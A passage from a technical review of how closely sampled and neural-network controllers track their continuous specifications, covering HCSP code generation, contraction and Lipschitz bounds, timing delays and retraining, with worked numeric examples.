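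The tool then translates the discretised model into SystemC, a C++ library for modelling hardware and software together. In the tank example, the outputs of the SystemC program and of a separate Matlab simulation both stay within the calculated error bounds.

*Automatically Generating SystemC Code from HCSP Formal Models* (2020) gives two sets of discretisation rules, one for runs of limited length and one for unlimited runs under extra conditions. It also proves that the SystemC code is approximately bisimilar to the HCSP model.

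### A better integrator and a limited horizon

The C generator that Wang and colleagues published in 2024 replaces the Euler method with the 4-stage Runge–Kutta method. Each step evaluates f at four points and uses a weighted average of the four slopes. For x' = −2x and a step of 0.1 s, it takes x from 1 to 0.818733, while the exact value is 0.818731. The error bound has the same form as before, but the term for the steps is now proportional to h⁴ instead of h:

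e^(LT) · ξ + C · h⁴ · (e^(LT) − 1)/L,

where C is a constant that depends on the equation. This is the bound for a whole number of steps, and the full formula adds terms for a shorter last step.

Wang and colleagues also drop the stability assumption and guarantee the match only up to a fixed time T. When an HCSP model describes a sampled controller as a periodic program, the model's differential equation is that of the plant with a held input. In the running example this is x' = x + u with u constant, whose solutions move away from their resting point. The 2016 theorem therefore doesn't apply to this sampled loop, even at sampling periods where the loop as a whole is stable, but the 2024 theorem does apply up to time T.

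With L = 1, extending T from 10 s to 20 s multiplies the bound on the step errors by about 22,000. To compensate, the Euler method would need steps about 22,000 times smaller, while Runge–Kutta would need steps about 12 times smaller.

The 2016 theorem shows only that a suitable step exists. Wang and colleagues give a rule for calculating one, which splits the tolerance in half:

- The integration error over the whole run may use up to ε/2. The rule puts the largest L and C of all the equations in the model into the error bound and finds the largest h that keeps it within this half.
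- The other half covers the plant's motion during a step, while the program's value stands still. If the state changes at a speed of at most U, then h must be less than ε/(2U).

The step h is the smaller of the two values. In the water tank, the level changes by at most about 1.17 per second, so a tolerance of 0.1 requires h to be below 0.043 s. A more accurate integrator can't relax this second limit, so Runge–Kutta helps most when the horizon is long or the equations are steep.

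The robustly safe condition and the conflict over guards both remain. For an equation that ends through its guard, the proof takes δ to be less than 2h. The step rule limits the state's movement in that time to ε, which is at most c, but the condition requires the state to move at least 2c.

### From the discrete model to C threads

The discretised model is still written in HCSP, so Wang and colleagues need a second proof for the translation to C. Each parallel process becomes a thread, and the threads communicate through the POSIX library, a standard interface for concurrent programs. The translation is difficult because the two languages handle messages differently. In HCSP, sending and receiving happen in a single step, whereas C threads take turns and use locks and signals to coordinate access to shared memory.

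A single HCSP message therefore corresponds to several steps in C. If the receiver is ready first, it registers that it is waiting. The sender then writes the value into a shared buffer and signals the receiver, which copies the value and signals back, and the sender finishes. Wang and colleagues match the HCSP message to the step where the receiver copies the value, and the other C steps to no change in the HCSP model. With this matching, they prove that the discretised model and the C program are exactly bisimilar. Since the tolerances of successive stages add up and this stage adds zero, the C program is within ε of the original model.

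The proof leaves out some of what happens on a real processor. Its error bound has no term for floating-point rounding. The generated program also tracks time with a clock variable for each thread. A wait of 0.1 s adds 0.1 to that thread's clock, and the global time is the lowest of all the clocks. Calculations add nothing to these clocks, however long the processor takes, so an engineer deploying the controller would have to show separately that the processor meets its deadlines. The code also simulates the plant, and the engineer would have to replace that part with sensors and actuators.

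Wang and colleagues contrast their generator with VeriPhy, a tool that preserves a model's safety properties in the controller code but not its behaviour as a whole.

### Cruise control

The main example is a cruise control system with separate processes for obstacle detection, speed control and the driver's panel. The generator turned the HCSP model into 3,500 to 4,000 lines of C. An older generator, which works directly from the engineering diagrams without a bisimulation proof, produced about 2,500 lines of somewhat more efficient code.

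In the test, the driver presses a button three times to set a speed of 3 m/s, and after 30 s presses another button twice to reduce it. An obstacle appears 35 m along the road after 10 s, moves ahead at 2 m/s, and leaves the road at 20 s. The speeds in the C program differed from those in a simulation of the HCSP model by 0.138% on average, or about 4 mm/s at 3 m/s. The two C programs differed from each other by 0.182%.

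This is good evidence that the translation works on a model of realistic size, but weak evidence about the tolerance. An average over one scenario can hide a large difference at a single moment, such as when the obstacle appears, and ε has to bound the largest difference in any run. Wang and colleagues state that the model is robustly safe, but they don't report its δ and c or the ε and h they used. The close agreement with the older generator also shows that code without a proof can do about as well in a test like this.

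### Handing over a train

In *HpC*, Xu, Talpin and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to systems whose connections change while they run. HpC is a hybrid version of the π-calculus, a theory of communicating programs in which one program can send another a communication channel. In their example, a train has channels for reading its position and speed and for setting its acceleration. The section of railway that holds these channels controls the train, and it sends them to the next section as the train approaches.

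The specification describes an ideal journey through two 5 km sections. The train accelerates at 1 m/s² for 0.8 km, cruises at 40 m/s until 9.2 km, and then brakes to a stop at 10 km. In the more realistic model, a controller reads the position and speed once a second and sets the acceleration to 1, 0 or −1 m/s², while disturbances such as wind and slope change the acceleration by up to 0.1 m/s². Xu and colleagues prove that the two models are approximately bisimilar, with tolerances of 0.4 km on position and zero on time. In simulation, the positions differed by at most about 0.205 km. For a journey on which the train is refused entry to the second section, they prove a tolerance of 0.3 km.

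Among the HCSP and HpC examples, the train example comes closest to comparing a continuous specification with a sampled implementation. Its specification has a fixed, continuous plan and its implementation has a controller that samples, whereas the water tank and cruise control results compare a model with a discretised copy that contains the same controller. Xu and colleagues also use a different proof method. They combine both trains into one model and use a barrier certificate, a function of the state that separates the states the model can reach from those in which the trains are 400 m or more apart. The resulting tolerance covers sampling, disturbances and the choice of control rule together, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from sampling. It is also large, so a safety proof for the ideal train carries over only if its margin is more than 400 m.

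Xu and colleagues prove that a Runge–Kutta program can approximate a single differential equation within any chosen tolerance, but they leave code generation for whole HpC models to future work.

### Do real systems meet the conditions?

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that stability and robust safety are very restrictive conditions in theory, but add that most real applications satisfy them. They support this in the 2016 paper only with the water tank, which satisfies the stability condition. The tank empties when the valve is closed, and if the valve stayed open the level would settle at about 19.7. Many heating and chemical processes settle in a similar way when their inputs are constant. A drone or a walking robot does not, and needs feedback to make it stable. The bounded-time versions of 2017 and later avoid this problem by dropping the stability condition.

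The claim is harder to defend for robust safety. Wang and colleagues describe calculating δ and c as very challenging, and the two tank studies estimated them by simulation. Safety proofs also usually cover a whole region of starting states. As the tank example shows, some state in such a region may well lead to a reading exactly on a threshold, even though this is unlikely for any single starting state. An engineer could exclude those states, or prove that both branches are safe near the threshold, but the published theorems include neither step.

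None of the worked examples contains a neural network. The tank's controller compares one number with two thresholds, and the train's controller chooses between three accelerations. In HCSP, a network could be written as a single assignment, u := N(x), where N is the function the network computes. This assignment could multiply an error in the discretised state by up to the network's Lipschitz constant.

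## How far can a sampled controller drift from its continuous specification?

The plant stays continuous in a deployed machine, unlike in most of the HCSP examples, so numerical integration adds no error. The program differs from the specification because it holds its output between samples. A few numbers describing the plant and the controller are enough to bound the resulting drift, and this bound can serve as the tolerance ε.

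### Holding the output acts like a disturbance

Let κ be the control law, so that the continuous specification is x' = f(x, κ(x)). The program computes κ from its latest sample and applies the result until the next update. If z is the current state of the sampled loop and z_s is the latest sample, the plant follows z' = f(z, κ(z_s)). We can rewrite this as

z' = f(z, κ(z)) + d, where d = f(z, κ(z_s)) − f(z, κ(z)).

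The sampled loop therefore behaves like the specification with a disturbance d added to it. Three steps bound the size of d:

1. The sample is at most h seconds old. If the state changes at a speed of at most M, then z and z_s are at most M·h apart.
2. The controller has a Lipschitz constant L_κ, so its outputs for these two states differ by at most L_κ·M·h.
3. If a unit change in the control changes the plant's rate by at most L_u, the disturbance is at most D = L_u·L_κ·M·h.

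In the running example, x' = x + u with u = −3x, u has coefficient 1, so L_u is 1, and L_κ is 3. The state z and the latest sample z_s both lie between −1 and 1, so the speed |z − 3z_s| is at most 4. With h = 0.01 s, D is 3 · 4 · 0.01 = 0.12.

M must be valid everywhere the sampled loop goes, but the calculation is meant to determine where that is. An engineer can avoid this circularity by computing M on the specification's reachable set widened by the safety margin. In the example, this region is |x| ≤ 1.1, and M rises to 4.4. If the resulting drift is smaller than the margin, the sampled loop can't reach the edge of the widened region, because M is valid until it gets there. When h is 0.01 s, the sampled state in the example shrinks at every update, so it never leaves |x| ≤ 1 and M = 4 is valid.

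### How the disturbance builds up

Suppose both loops start from the same state, and let g be the gap between their states over time. The disturbance widens g by at most D per second. How tightly we can bound the effect of the loop's own dynamics depends on what we know about them.

If we know only a Lipschitz constant L for the closed loop, two states a distance g apart may separate at a rate of up to L·g. The gap then grows at a rate of at most L·g + D, and by time T it is at most

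D · (e^(LT) − 1)/L.

If the closed loop has a contraction rate λ, its dynamics shrink the gap g at a rate of at least λ·g, while the disturbance widens it at a rate of at most D. The gap therefore grows at a rate of at most D − λ·g. This bound falls to zero at g = D/λ, so a gap that starts at zero never exceeds D/λ. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021), a tutorial, proves this for any bounded disturbance, with the tighter limit (D/λ) · (1 − e^(−λT)) at time T.

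In the example, L and λ are both 2. The table gives the bounds for h = 0.01 s and the actual gap when the state starts at x = 1.

| Time | Lipschitz bound | Contraction bound | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.103 | 0.038 | 0.0056 |
| 1 s | 0.38 | 0.052 | 0.0041 |
| 5 s | 1,322 | 0.060 | 0.000006 |

The contraction bound of 0.06 is below the safety margin of 0.1, so the safety proof carries over to the program for all time. The Lipschitz bound exceeds the margin after 0.49 s and is too large to be useful by 5 s. Like the Euler bound, it ignores convergence. It must also hold for the loop x' = 2x, which has the same Lipschitz constant, L = 2, and whose gaps do grow as e^(2t).

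With the contraction bound, pairing the two loops' states at equal times gives an approximate bisimulation with ε = D/λ and no timing tolerance. The same pairing is valid only up to a chosen time T with the Lipschitz bound.

Some useful systems don't contract. The train in Banach and colleagues' study follows a fixed braking plan without feedback, so nothing corrects a difference in position. They bound the drift with a general theorem about differential equations, and the bound contains the factor e^T, where T is the stopping time in seconds. When the train stops from 30 m/s in a minute with ten braking steps, the bound is about 6 × 10^26 m, while the actual difference is 30 m. Smaller steps reduce the bound, but reducing it to 30 m would take more than 10^26 steps.

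The plant's structure gives a much better estimate. The two braking rates never differ by more than 0.09 m/s², which changes the position by at most 164 m over 60 s. A system without contraction can therefore still have a usable bound over a limited time, if the engineer uses more than its Lipschitz constant.

### Systems with several state variables

When the state has more than one variable, two runs can converge even though the ordinary distance between them does not always shrink. For example, if the control u sets the acceleration of a cart with position p and speed v, then p' = v and v' = u. With u = −p − v, any two runs converge. But when two carts have the same speed and different positions, the rate of change of the ordinary distance between their states is zero, so no positive λ works.

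A weighted distance solves this problem. If Δp and Δv are the differences in position and speed, the quantity √(Δp² + Δp·Δv + Δv²) always shrinks at a rate of 0.5. Converting back to ordinary distance multiplies the bound by a factor χ, which measures how unevenly the weighting stretches different directions. *Generalization in Supervised Learning Through Riemannian Contraction* (2022) gives the general bound as χD/λ for two runs with the same start, and refers to Lohmiller and Slotine (1998) for the proof. For the cart, χ is √3, so the tolerance is about 3.5D. Using the weighted rate but leaving out χ would give 2D, which the theorem does not support.

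### When the check fails

At h = 0.02 s, D doubles to 0.24 and the contraction bound becomes 0.12, which is larger than the margin. The check fails because this bound overestimates the gap, which actually peaks at about 0.011. The loop is safe at every period up to 0.69 s.

We can see where the estimate loses accuracy. At h = 0.01 s, the bound of 0.06 is about eleven times the actual peak of 0.0056:

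- M = 4 is about twice the actual top speed. Right after a sample the state and the sample are equal, so the speed is at most 2, and it rises only slightly during the hold.
- The bound treats every sample as h seconds old, while the average age is h/2. This accounts for another factor of two.
- The bound assumes that the state keeps moving at top speed. In fact it slows down as it approaches zero, and the disturbance shrinks with it. The gap is roughly 3h·t·e^(−2t), which peaks at half a second. This accounts for a factor of about 2.7.

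Tightening the speed bound alone is enough to pass the check at h = 0.02 s. The speed during a hold of that length is at most 2.04, which gives a tolerance of 0.061. The check passes for periods up to about 0.017 s with the speed bound M = 4, and up to about 0.032 s with the tighter bound. The exact comparison of the two loops passes up to about 0.15 s. An engineer whose check fails can therefore tighten the analysis before buying a faster processor.

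Steeper control laws make the check harder to pass, even though the loop contracts faster. For u = −kx, the same rough method gives M = k + 1 and λ = k − 1, so the tolerance is k(k + 1)h/(k − 1).

| k | Contraction rate λ | Check passes for h below | Loop is stable for h below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.017 s | 0.69 s |
| 10 | 9 | 0.0082 s | 0.20 s |
| 100 | 99 | 0.00098 s | 0.020 s |

Raising k increases both the controller's sensitivity and the speed of the state, so D grows roughly as k² while λ grows only as k. A strongly contracting loop may therefore still need very fast sampling.

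### The maximum allowable sampling period

Control theorists who study emulation have focused mainly on stability. *Integral versions of input-to-state stability for dual-rate nonlinear sampled-data systems* (2018) notes that designing the controller in discrete time can usually give similar results at lower sampling rates than emulation. A controller designed this way may have no continuous safety proof to carry over.

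Nešić, Teel and Carnevale, in *Explicit computation of the sampling period in emulation of controllers*, give a formula for the maximum allowable sampling period, below which they can guarantee that an emulated loop is stable. They treat the hold error as a variable that grows between samples and returns to zero at each sample. The formula uses two constants. One, a, limits how fast the hold error can drive its own growth directly. The other, b, limits how strongly it can do so indirectly, by disturbing the plant's state. If b is larger than a, the limit on the period is

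arctan(r)/(a·r), where r = √((b/a)² − 1).

If a and b are equal, the limit is 1/a.

The worked example is a two-state nonlinear plant with some uncertain coefficients. With a = 2 and b = 3.086, the formula limits the sampling period to 0.368 s. Two earlier bounds for the same system were 0.09 and 0.143 s. In simulations, the loop was stable at periods below 1 s. For the linear running example, a is 3 and b can be any number above 3, so the limit is 1/3 s, about half the true value of 0.69 s.

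A period that passes this test may still be too long for a safety proof to carry over. At h = 0.2 s the formula guarantees that the running example is stable, but its gap of 0.139 from the specification is larger than the margin.

### Delays and irregular timing

The derivation of D uses the sampling period only as a limit on the age of the sample. If the program takes time to compute, or if samples arrive irregularly, we can replace h with A, the greatest age that a sample reaches while its output is in use:

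D = L_u·L_κ·M·A.

A program keeps using an old sample until it has taken a new one and computed a new output. So A is at most the longest interval between samples plus the longest computing delay. If samples in the running example arrive 8 to 12 ms apart and computing takes up to 1 ms, A is 13 ms and the tolerance is 0.078, which passes. If the program may also lose one sample, A rises to 25 ms and the tolerance to 0.15, which fails. The computing delay of the slowest network that Cao and colleagues timed would raise the tolerance for a 10 ms period only from 0.06 to 0.062.

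At the start of a run, before the program has computed its first output, no sample is in use, so A is undefined. The bound covers this period only if the initial output comes from a recent enough reading of the state. An arbitrary initial output, such as zero, needs a separate calculation.

Some programs deliberately use the same one-period delay as the ACAS Xu model, a scheme called logical execution time. The delay makes timing predictable as long as the computation takes less than one period, but each sample is two periods old by the time the output computed from it is replaced. In the running example with h = 0.01 s, so A is 0.02 s, the check fails with the rough value of M and passes with the better one.

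Missed deadlines make samples older still. Hobbs, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Analysis of Embedded Controllers under Implementation Platform Timing Uncertainties*, study programs that use logical execution time and may miss up to N deadlines in a row. If the program keeps its last output after a miss, the greatest age depends on what happens to the late computation:

- If the program stops it and starts again from a new sample, the greatest age is N + 2 periods.
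- If the program lets it finish, the result comes from a sample that is already old, and further misses may follow. The greatest age is then 2N + 2 periods.

For N = 3 these are five and eight periods. With M = 4, the running example would need a sampling period below 3.3 ms in the first case and 2.1 ms in the second. If a program instead sets its output to zero after a miss, the age of the sample no longer limits the disturbance, which can be as large as the effect of the whole missing command. In the running example, that effect is 3 at x = 1, compared with 0.12 from an ordinary hold.

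Hobbs and colleagues compute how far the possible patterns of met and missed deadlines can move the state from its ideal path, whereas a bound based on the greatest age assumes that the worst delay always occurs. A run of 100 steps has up to 2^100 patterns, so they group the runs by the number of deadlines just missed, or follow all patterns for a few steps and then enclose the results in simple shapes. A cruder method that ignores the order of the misses generally gave bounds too loose to be practical. In an electric steering example with up to three consecutive misses, some of 100 random runs left the permitted envelope, although the system was stable. Their method handles linear plants and linear controllers over a limited time, so a neural controller would need a different way of computing the reachable states.

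Finding A can be difficult. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues point out in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* that caches and pipelines make computing times vary widely, with rare but very long delays. This makes a tight limit hard to find, and a cautious one may be far longer than almost every actual delay. They therefore allow some missed deadlines and count a system as safe if its path stays within a set distance of the ideal one. In both studies, the ideal path is that of a sampled program that meets every deadline. To compare a program that misses deadlines with the continuous specification, an engineer also has to add the tolerance for ordinary sampling.

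### What happens between samples

Two systems can match at every sampling instant and still differ dangerously in between. Suppose a drone must keep its position below 1.1 m and its program samples once a second. At one sample the drone is at 1 m and moving outwards at 1 m/s, and the program holds an acceleration of −2 m/s² until the next sample. One second later the drone is back at 1 m, so both samples are within the limit, but halfway between them the drone was at 1.25 m, which is over it.

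Models that move in whole sampling periods miss such excursions. *Robust Decidability of Sampled-Data Control of Nonlinear Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Liu, 2019) covers them by adding a margin of (M + δ)·h/2, where δ is the size of any additional disturbance. Every moment is within h/2 of a sampling instant, so the state can't be further than this margin from its value at the nearest sample. The drone's speed never exceeds 1 m/s during the hold, so the margin for its position is 0.5 m. That is twice the actual excursion, but it is enough to expose the danger.

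The bound D/λ doesn't need Liu's allowance. The disturbance limit D and the inequality for the gap both apply at every moment of a hold, so the tolerance covers the whole path. The bound that Banach and colleagues use for the train also applies throughout the stop. The deviations that Hobbs and colleagues compute apply only at the sampling steps, so a proof about the continuous plant would have to add Liu's allowance to them.

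The allowance can be large when sampling is slow. In the running example with h = 0.1 s, the exact gap of 0.061 is within the margin. Comparing at the samples gives about the same figure, but the speed can reach 2.2, so the allowance adds 0.11 and the total exceeds the margin.

A sampled system can predict how a measurement changes between samples instead of holding it constant. *From Continuous-Time Design to Sampled-Data Design of Nonlinear Observers* (2008) applies this approach to observers, programs that estimate a plant's full state from partial measurements. It adds a predictor to a continuous design and gives explicit bounds on the estimation error between samples. The method also tolerates changes in the sampling schedule. A controller that uses such an estimate has an additional input error, which its Lipschitz constant L_κ multiplies just as it multiplies the error from an old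 sample.

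## Which assumptions does a neural controller break?

The tolerance D/λ requires a contraction rate for the closed loop and a Lipschitz constant for the controller. The HCSP theorems also require the state to stay away from the boundaries where a program changes branch. A network can imitate a control law closely and still lack these properties, because training usually penalises errors at the training points but not steep slopes between them.

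### Stability and contraction

Suppose that training in the running example produces N(x) = −3x + s(x) instead of −3x. The error s is a sawtooth that alternates between −0.05 and 0.05 with slopes of 63 and −63, rising through zero at x = 0. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute N for |x| ≤ 1.1 with about 1,400 nodes, roughly one for each corner of the sawtooth. Real training errors are less regular, but this one is easy to calculate with. Since s is zero at 1,387 evenly spaced points in this range, N would have no error on a training set made up of those points.

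If the network acts at every instant, the closed loop is x' = −2x + s(x). It has 31 equilibria, the points from −0.0231 to 0.0231 where s(x) = 2x. Sixteen of them attract nearby states, and the other 15, including 0, repel them. A run that starts at 1 therefore settles at 0.0231 rather than 0.

The system here has more than one resting point, so it fails the stability condition in the 2016 HCSP theorem, which allows only one. Yan and colleagues note that every incrementally stable system meets this condition, so this system isn't incrementally stable either. Contraction also fails, because two runs that sit at different resting points never get closer, however we weight the distance. On the rising edges of the sawtooth, nearby states separate at a rate of 61 per second.

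The only remaining bound is the one that assumes just a Lipschitz constant. This constant is 66 for the network and 65 for the closed loop. With a sampling period of h = 0.01 s, the bound exceeds the safety margin of 0.1 after 0.019 s, which is less than two sampling periods.

Yan and colleagues also state a test for incremental stability that examines only pairs of nearby states far from the origin. If we confine the sawtooth to |x| ≤ 0.1, the loop passes this test but still has 31 resting points. An engineer who uses the test on a network therefore needs a separate proof near the origin.

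The loop is still safe, although the proof method can't show it. Whenever |x| is above 0.025, the term −2x outweighs the sawtooth and moves the state back towards zero.

### Using a simpler law as the specification

The method works again if the continuous specification contains the smooth law u = −3x instead of the network. The program then computes this law plus an error of at most η = 0.05, and the error simply adds to the disturbance from holding the output:

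D = L_u · (L_κ·M·h + η).

L_κ is now the Lipschitz constant of the law, which is 3. The network error raises the top speed M from 4 to 4.05. With h = 0.01 s, D is 3 · 4.05 · 0.01 + 0.05, or about 0.17, and dividing by λ = 2 gives a tolerance of about 0.086. This is below the margin of 0.1, so the check passes. Sampling accounts for 0.061 of the tolerance and the network for 0.025. The slope of the sawtooth doesn't appear in the calculation.

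This guarantees that the program stays close to a loop that converges, but not that the program itself converges. Mestres, Cortés and Sontag (2025) similarly note in *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* that the gap between a loop and its neural approximation can be bounded in terms of the network error, and that the bound is stronger if the original loop contracts. In one of their simulations, a network with four layers of 64 neurons steers a point around three round obstacles towards the origin. The runs they show are safe but end in a small neighbourhood of the origin. When an optimiser refines the network's output at each step, the point converges to the origin.

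Changing the specification has two drawbacks. First, someone must find a law that is safe, contracting and Lipschitz, and prove that it has these properties. A network trained by trial and error may not be based on any such law. Even if a network is based on a law, that law may not be smooth. Mestres and colleagues note that controllers that solve an optimisation problem at every state can fail to be Lipschitz or even continuous.

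Using a neural controller also requires a proof that the network error stays below η over the whole region. Mestres and colleagues assume such a bound and acknowledge that training does not guarantee one. In theory, a large enough network can reach any desired accuracy, but by the estimate they cite, halving the error takes 16 times as many parameters for a problem with two inputs and two constraints, and 2^100 times as many for ten of each.

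Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, show how to get a bound from the training data. They study networks that imitate model predictive control, which plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step. Let η_D be the largest error at any training point, and let r be the greatest distance from any state in the region to the nearest training point. Moving from a training point to a state at most r away changes the law's output by at most L_law · r and the network's output by at most L_net · r. The error is therefore at most

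η = η_D + (L_law + L_net) · r.

For the sawtooth network and its 1,387 training points, η_D is 0 and r is 0.0008. The two Lipschitz constants are 3 and 66, so the formula gives 0.055, close to the true error of 0.05. The tolerance becomes 0.088, and the check still passes.

The network's Lipschitz constant appears again, but it now multiplies the spacing of the training data instead of the distance the plant moves between samples. An engineer can reduce that spacing by adding training points, without buying a faster processor. Adding points is practical with one state variable, but with six the same spacing would take 1,387^6 points, or about 7 × 10^18.

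Alsmeier and colleagues trained two networks, each with two hidden layers of ten neurons, to swing up a simulated pendulum using 350 training points. They trained the first in the ordinary way. For the second, they also penalised large weights and differences between the slopes of the network and the original controller.

| Training | Largest error at a training point | Lipschitz constant | Time steps that broke a constraint |
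|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.23 | 384 | 47% |
| With the added penalties | 1.82 | 208 | 40% |

The formula is far too loose to be useful here. With 350 evenly spaced points, some states are about 0.2 from the nearest one, so the ordinary network's slope alone adds about 77 to the error bound. A controller would have to withstand disturbances nearly eight times as strong as the maximum torque gravity exerts on this pendulum, which is 9.81. In the simulation, the ordinary network's output never differed from the original controller's by more than 2.98. Alsmeier and colleagues suggest restricting the region to states the loop can reach, where the errors tend to be smaller.

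### How steep is a network?

If the specification contains the network, its Lipschitz constant enters the hold error directly. The constant also helps bound η, as in the formula above. The simplest way to bound the constant itself is to multiply the constants of the network's layers. This works because, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, the constant of a composition of any two functions is at most the product of their constants. A ReLU has a constant of 1, so the bound for a ReLU network is the product of the constants of its weight matrices. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* describes this bound as easy to compute but typically loose.

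The product rule gives a loose bound even for the two-node network from the running example, −3 · ReLU(x) + 3 · ReLU(−x). Its layers have Lipschitz constants of √2 and 3√2, so the product is 6, twice the true value. The rule allows for both nodes being active at once, which never happens. Using 6 instead of 3 raises the tolerance for h = 0.01 s from 0.06 to 0.12, and the check fails even though the network reproduces the control law exactly.

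A more accurate method, LipSDP, accounts for how the layers fit together by solving an optimisation problem over matrices. But it assumes only that the slope of every ReLU lies between 0 and 1, which allows both ReLUs in this network to have slope 1 at once. The output would then be −6x, so LipSDP can't give a bound below 6 for this network either.

Restricting the range of inputs can tighten the bound on the Lipschitz constant. For x between 0.5 and 1, the second node is always off and the first is always on, so the network is a straight line with slope −3. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) applies this idea to deep networks. Its algorithm calculates the range of each node's input, layer by layer, and uses this range to narrow the possible slopes. The computing time grows linearly with the number of layers, whereas LipSDP's grows exponentially. Computing the exact constant is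 NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for all networks.

Xu and Sivaranjani compared the methods on randomly generated networks. For one with 30 layers of 128 neurons, the product bound was about 3 × 10^10, while the slope at the centre of the test region was 0.0015. The true Lipschitz constant lies between these figures, since the slope at one point is only a lower limit. As the region shrank, the bound from the most accurate version of the algorithm dropped sharply at a radius of 1/25 and approached the slope at the centre. Their bounds hold throughout the region, so they can be used in a proof.

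Deep random networks exaggerate how loose the product bound is, because every extra layer multiplies the looseness. Many controllers have only a few layers. For a trained network with three hidden layers that recognises handwritten digits, the product bound was 236. Using local bounds instead, Xu and Sivaranjani could guarantee the network's answers against input changes about six times as large, on average, as the product bound allowed.

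Local bounds suit sampled control because the state moves only a short distance between updates, at most 0.04 in the running example with h = 0.01 s. But the proof needs a bound around every state that the loop may reach. Covering |x| ≤ 1 takes 25 intervals of radius 0.04, and the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does for grids. Local bounds also do not help with the sawtooth network, which is steep everywhere.

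### Networks that choose among commands

Some networks choose from a list of commands instead of outputting a number such as a force. The ACAS Xu networks give a score to each of several turning commands, and the program issues the command with the best score. The output jumps wherever two commands tie for the best score, so it has no Lipschitz constant there. These decision boundaries are guards, and the HCSP theorems require every reading to be more than a distance c from them.

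No useful controller of this kind can meet that condition for a whole region of starting states. If runs start from every state in an interval, they all receive the same commands until the first update at which two of them receive different ones. The states the runs have reached at that update therefore form one connected piece. This piece has states on both sides of a decision boundary, so it also contains a state on the boundary, where the condition fails for every c. The condition can hold for the whole interval only if every run receives the same sequence of commands, which means the controller never responds to the state.

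The argument applies equally to a thermostat or the water tank, but an engineer can read the tank's thresholds from the program. A network's boundaries lie wherever two of its scores are equal, and finding them takes a separate analysis.

How much a wrong choice matters depends on what the commands do near the boundary. Suppose a network controls the plant x' = x + u by choosing u = −3 when x is positive and u = 3 otherwise. Both commands push the state towards the boundary at 0. With h = 0.01 s, the state reaches 0 and then moves back and forth across it, staying within about 0.03. It keeps violating the condition, but this does no harm. The choice matters more when an aircraft can pass another on the left or on the right. Two runs that start from almost the same state may take opposite sides, and a smaller h doesn't bring them back together.

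Blending the commands would remove the jump, but an equal blend of a left turn and a right turn would keep the aircraft flying straight, which could lead it into the other aircraft. The blend could use the softmax function, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1. Luo and colleagues show that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, not 1 as some earlier papers reported, so the blended command has a Lipschitz constant as well.

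A one-directional guarantee is still possible if the specification allows any command whose score is close to the best. Suppose each score has a Lipschitz constant L_s, and the program's state is within ε of the specification's. At the specification's state, the program's chosen command then scores within 2·L_s·ε of the best command. If the specification allows every command in this range, it can match whatever the program does, which gives an approximate simulation and is enough for safety. The safety proof must cover every combination of permitted choices, and the number of combinations multiplies with each close decision. The controller also does not reduce the gap between the two states while a command is fixed, so the tolerance usually holds only for a limited time.

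A ReLU changes slope at zero, but its output doesn't jump. Inputs of 0.01 and −0.01 give outputs of 0.01 and 0, so a small error in the input stays small. But if an engineer writes each ReLU in HCSP as a test, "if x > 0 then y := x, else y := 0", the robustly safe condition has to hold at every node of the network, and the theorem needlessly fails to apply. Writing y := (x + |x|)/2 gives the same result without a test.

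### Images and instructions instead of states

All the comparisons so far assume that the controller reads the plant's state, perhaps slightly late. A controller with a camera receives an image, which also depends on lighting, weather, dirt on the lens and whatever else is in view. Two images of the same state can produce different commands, so the controller is no longer a function of the state alone. Bounding η would require checking every image the camera might produce, and nobody has an exact description of that set.

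If one part of the software estimates the state from the image and another part computes the command, a conditional guarantee survives. If the estimate is off by at most ρ, the disturbance limit becomes

D = L_u · (L_κ · (M·h + ρ) + η).

With h = 0.01 s and η = 0.05, the running example passes for ρ up to about 0.009. This proves that the program is safe as long as the estimate is that accurate. For an estimator that works from images, the accuracy is usually measured in tests.

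Tests support much weaker statements than proofs. If an estimator stays within ρ on 1,000 independent test images, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.3% of images of the same kind. A controller that uses 50 images a second processes 3,000 a minute, so this still allows up to nine failures a minute. Successive images are also similar, so the failures may come one after another, leaving the plant no time to recover between them.

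Many newer robots have no separate estimate to check. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's latest robot model as a vision-language-action model, a network that takes images and written or spoken instructions and produces movements. The instructions are another input without a known limit. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind also released a test of hundreds of harmful requests disguised as normal ones. Its model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier robotics model. This is a large improvement, but a success rate on a list of prompts can't replace a bound that holds for all prompts.

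A recurrent network, such as the one in the humanoid example, causes a smaller problem because its output depends on past inputs as well as the current one. The state used in the comparison therefore has to include the network's memory, and a contraction proof has to cover the plant and the memory together.

### Retraining

Retraining changes the function the network computes, so a relation proved for the old program does not cover the new one, even if the new network scores better on every test. The new network can be more accurate on average and still have a larger error at some state, and η depends on the largest error.

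How much work this causes depends on the specification. If the specification contains the network, the engineer has to repeat both the safety proof and the comparison. If it contains a simpler law, the safety proof, the contraction rate and the hold-error calculation remain valid, and only η needs a new bound. In the running example with h = 0.01 s, any network with η below about 0.077 passes. The engineer can set this limit before training and check each new version against it, or bound the difference between the new version and the old one.

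### Size

The networks in these studies are small. The two pendulum networks have 151 parameters each. The ACAS Xu networks have about 17,000 each, assuming four bytes per parameter. Xu and Sivaranjani bounded the Lipschitz constants of larger networks, with 60 layers of up to 120 neurons each, or more than 800,000 weights. But those networks were random and had only five inputs, and a Lipschitz bound is only one part of a proof about a closed loop.

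OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model from 2024 for general robot control, has 7 billion parameters, about 400,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. Its input image has many thousands of pixel values. Methods that divide the input range into pieces are already impractical with a few dozen inputs, so faster computers alone won't make them practical for general robot models.

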